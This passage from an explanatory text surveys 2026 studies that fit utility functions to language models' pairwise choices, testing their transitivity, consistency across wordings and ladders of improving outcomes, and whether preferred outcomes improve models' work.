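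The two approaches are compatible for narrow tasks, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions where people are willing to put their values on one scale. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies a model that receives the utilities along with the case. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease. Treatment is the better choice if

0.2 × (gain from treating a sick patient) > 0.8 × (loss from treating a healthy one)

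that is, if the gain is more than four times the loss. The model should apply whatever numbers it receives without letting them change its estimate of 20%. The paper trains a model to do this consistently across eight equivalent wordings of each problem. It then withholds the utilities and puts irrelevant text in their place. The evidence still supports a probability, but it no longer determines what to do, and a competent model should recognise this.

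### Fitting numbers to a model's choices

Researchers can also work backwards from a trained model's choices to a utility function that might explain them. A weak standard for saying that the model "has" this function is that it fits the choices researchers have collected. A stronger standard is that it also predicts choices about new outcomes. A still stronger one is that the function guides what the model does in its ordinary work, when nobody is asking which outcome it prefers.

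Mazeika and colleagues first tested how well a utility function fits the choices of 23 language models. They showed each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required it to answer only "A" or "B". Models often choose an option because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

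To turn these probabilities into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between two independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, so the probability of choosing x over y is

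P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, x wins 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, x wins only 69% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the choices.

The scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But it measures distances between outcomes by how reliably the model chooses between them, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles. Whether the two kinds of distance agree is a separate question.

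Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the average of its prizes' utilities. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, under 1% of triples of options formed a circle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple program could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. This suggests that the model stores relevant information, though not that it uses the information to decide.

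Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N units of each good. When two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by 2.3a, ten units of one are worth one unit of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. Its choices between money now and money later also fitted a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, so no single discount factor describes them.

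### One ranking or several?

Later studies confirm that a single function can fit a model's choices well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the Thurstonian method on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and political policies. One fit per model for each kind of outcome gave 28 fits, which predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

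Buchanan and Foster (2026) use a more direct method in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A language model gives each possible next word or fragment a score, called a logit, and then chooses using the formula for Boltzmann rationality, with logits in place of utilities and a setting called temperature in place of 1/β. If two options have logits of 2 and 1 and all others have a negligible chance, the model chooses the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster can therefore read the "utilities" directly from models whose internals are open.

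The formula holds for any logits, so calling them utilities is informative only if an option keeps its score when the rest of the question changes. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and every model's choices were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change its score, as could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. The order of the options stayed fairly stable but the strength of preference did not, so the instability mainly affected choices between options that were nearly tied.

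Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found instability even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They then tested a condition that holds whenever choices come from one set of scores plus equal noise: if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this condition too often for chance to explain.

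This result counts against equal noise as well as against a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows each outcome its own variance, so it can break the condition. If outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8, 0.1 and 0.1, A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 76% of the time. Circular preferences are harder to explain this way, because under the formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

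Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each free of circles, and in effect picks one at random before each choice. Circles can then appear in the totals, as they did for the three groups of judges who ranked three responses. A mixture of rankings often predicted new data better than a single one. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human respondents and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method was less reliable when there were as many as five rankings. The idea that these rankings are rival systems of value, inherited from the many people who wrote the training text, is more speculative. The effective number was 4.86 when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of cities, where only one ranking is correct, so some of the variety may come from different ways of guessing.

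Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more strictly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two moral violations was worse, such as a violation of loyalty or one of sanctity. They gave each model six sets of examples in two presentation orders, which made 60 sets of choices. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities from the first word of each answer.

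| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| A single ranking agrees with at least half of the choices on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| A single ranking agrees with at least nine tenths of the choices on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of rankings can fail to explain an AI model's choices even when a majority ranking exists. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under a mixture their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time, the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.49 = 2.47, so no mixture could produce these choices. Every mixture in Chawla and colleagues' model would stay within the limit of 2. Several rankings may therefore predict an AI model's choices better than one does, even if the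 choices don't come from a mixture of rankings.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders to cancel a bias towards the first option, which is sensible, but averaging can produce a ranking that the model never follows on any one occasion.

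Agreement about order is also not enough when a system needs amounts. Some shopping and booking assistants use a language model to estimate how much their user would pay for something, and then estimate the user's utility function from those figures. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $250, and up to $380 for another that costs $300. The traveller would gain $50 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $30 before the two were equally good. If the model gives $10 when prompted for that amount directly, no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates.

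In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question for flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies in six models, and averaging over repeated answers did not remove them. The models were judging a user's preferences rather than their own. If those preferences fit a dollar scale, a model that gives inconsistent answers must be wrong about some of them, though a consistent model could also be wrong.

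### Climbing a ladder

In all these studies, a fitted function had to account for choices among a fixed list of items. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that a real preference should also extend to new cases. If a model chooses to fund a village clinic rather than a library, it should still choose the clinic when the clinic treats more patients.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave a ladder of seven statements. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, people revised them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was an improvement. A hundred ladders survived. The researchers compared every rung with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and outside statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall:

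p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table shows the percentage that never fell, for models tested both ways:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The models did recognise which rungs were better. When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher one about 99% of the time. So it could prefer the larger clinic to the smaller one and the smaller one to the library, but still prefer the library to the larger clinic.

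A curve fails if the ladder statement loses even one more answer out of 20 than on the rung below, and most failures were small. The closest curve that never falls fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.932. The rungs also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. Given one case in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it did not, the prediction scored the first higher 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the rungs. The models' preferences therefore extend roughly to new cases, but not as a stable ranking would.

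The percentages are also a poor way to rank the models, because a flat curve counts as a pass. A model that chose the library every time, however good the clinic became, would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6, which had also drafted the ladders, had notably flat curves, so its high score may partly reflect a weak response to the improvements.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence grows with scale, but GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved results for all three GPT-5.4 models but worsened them for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Results also varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, which are deeper on some subjects than on others.

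### Working for a preferred cause

A ranking that fits a model's answers may have no influence on anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by turning outcomes into prizes. They asked their seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome went with which. The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons, and also tried other changes to the prompt:

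| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plain request for effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, whereas asking for effort helped in 25. The models could therefore have done better work, and the judges could recognise it. Larger gaps in utility didn't change the result, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize.

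Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate the models, and so are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that offering a model an outcome it prefers does not improve its work. A conscientious translator may care a great deal which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for either. Quality did drop for harmful causes, which shows that a stated consequence can affect a model's work. But the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the drop may come from that training.

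Preferences may affect what a model recommends more than how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated preferences with their behaviour in games. It uses only the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. Predictions based on the stated preferences were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would secure for themselves. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

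Some AI systems have the job of choosing between options. An AI investment adviser that picks the safer of two funds acts on its attitude to risk, whether or not that attitude affects other tasks, such as writing an essay. Buchanan and Foster found that models from different companies choose different portfolios from the same options. They also trained an open model to match risk attitudes they had set in advance, and its choices came close to the targets. In a task this narrow, a developer can replace the utility function a model acquired with one the client has chosen.

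Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models of the time because of the cost, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found suggests that the newer systems would make more coherent choices, but the results for the GPT-5.4 family are a reason to doubt this.
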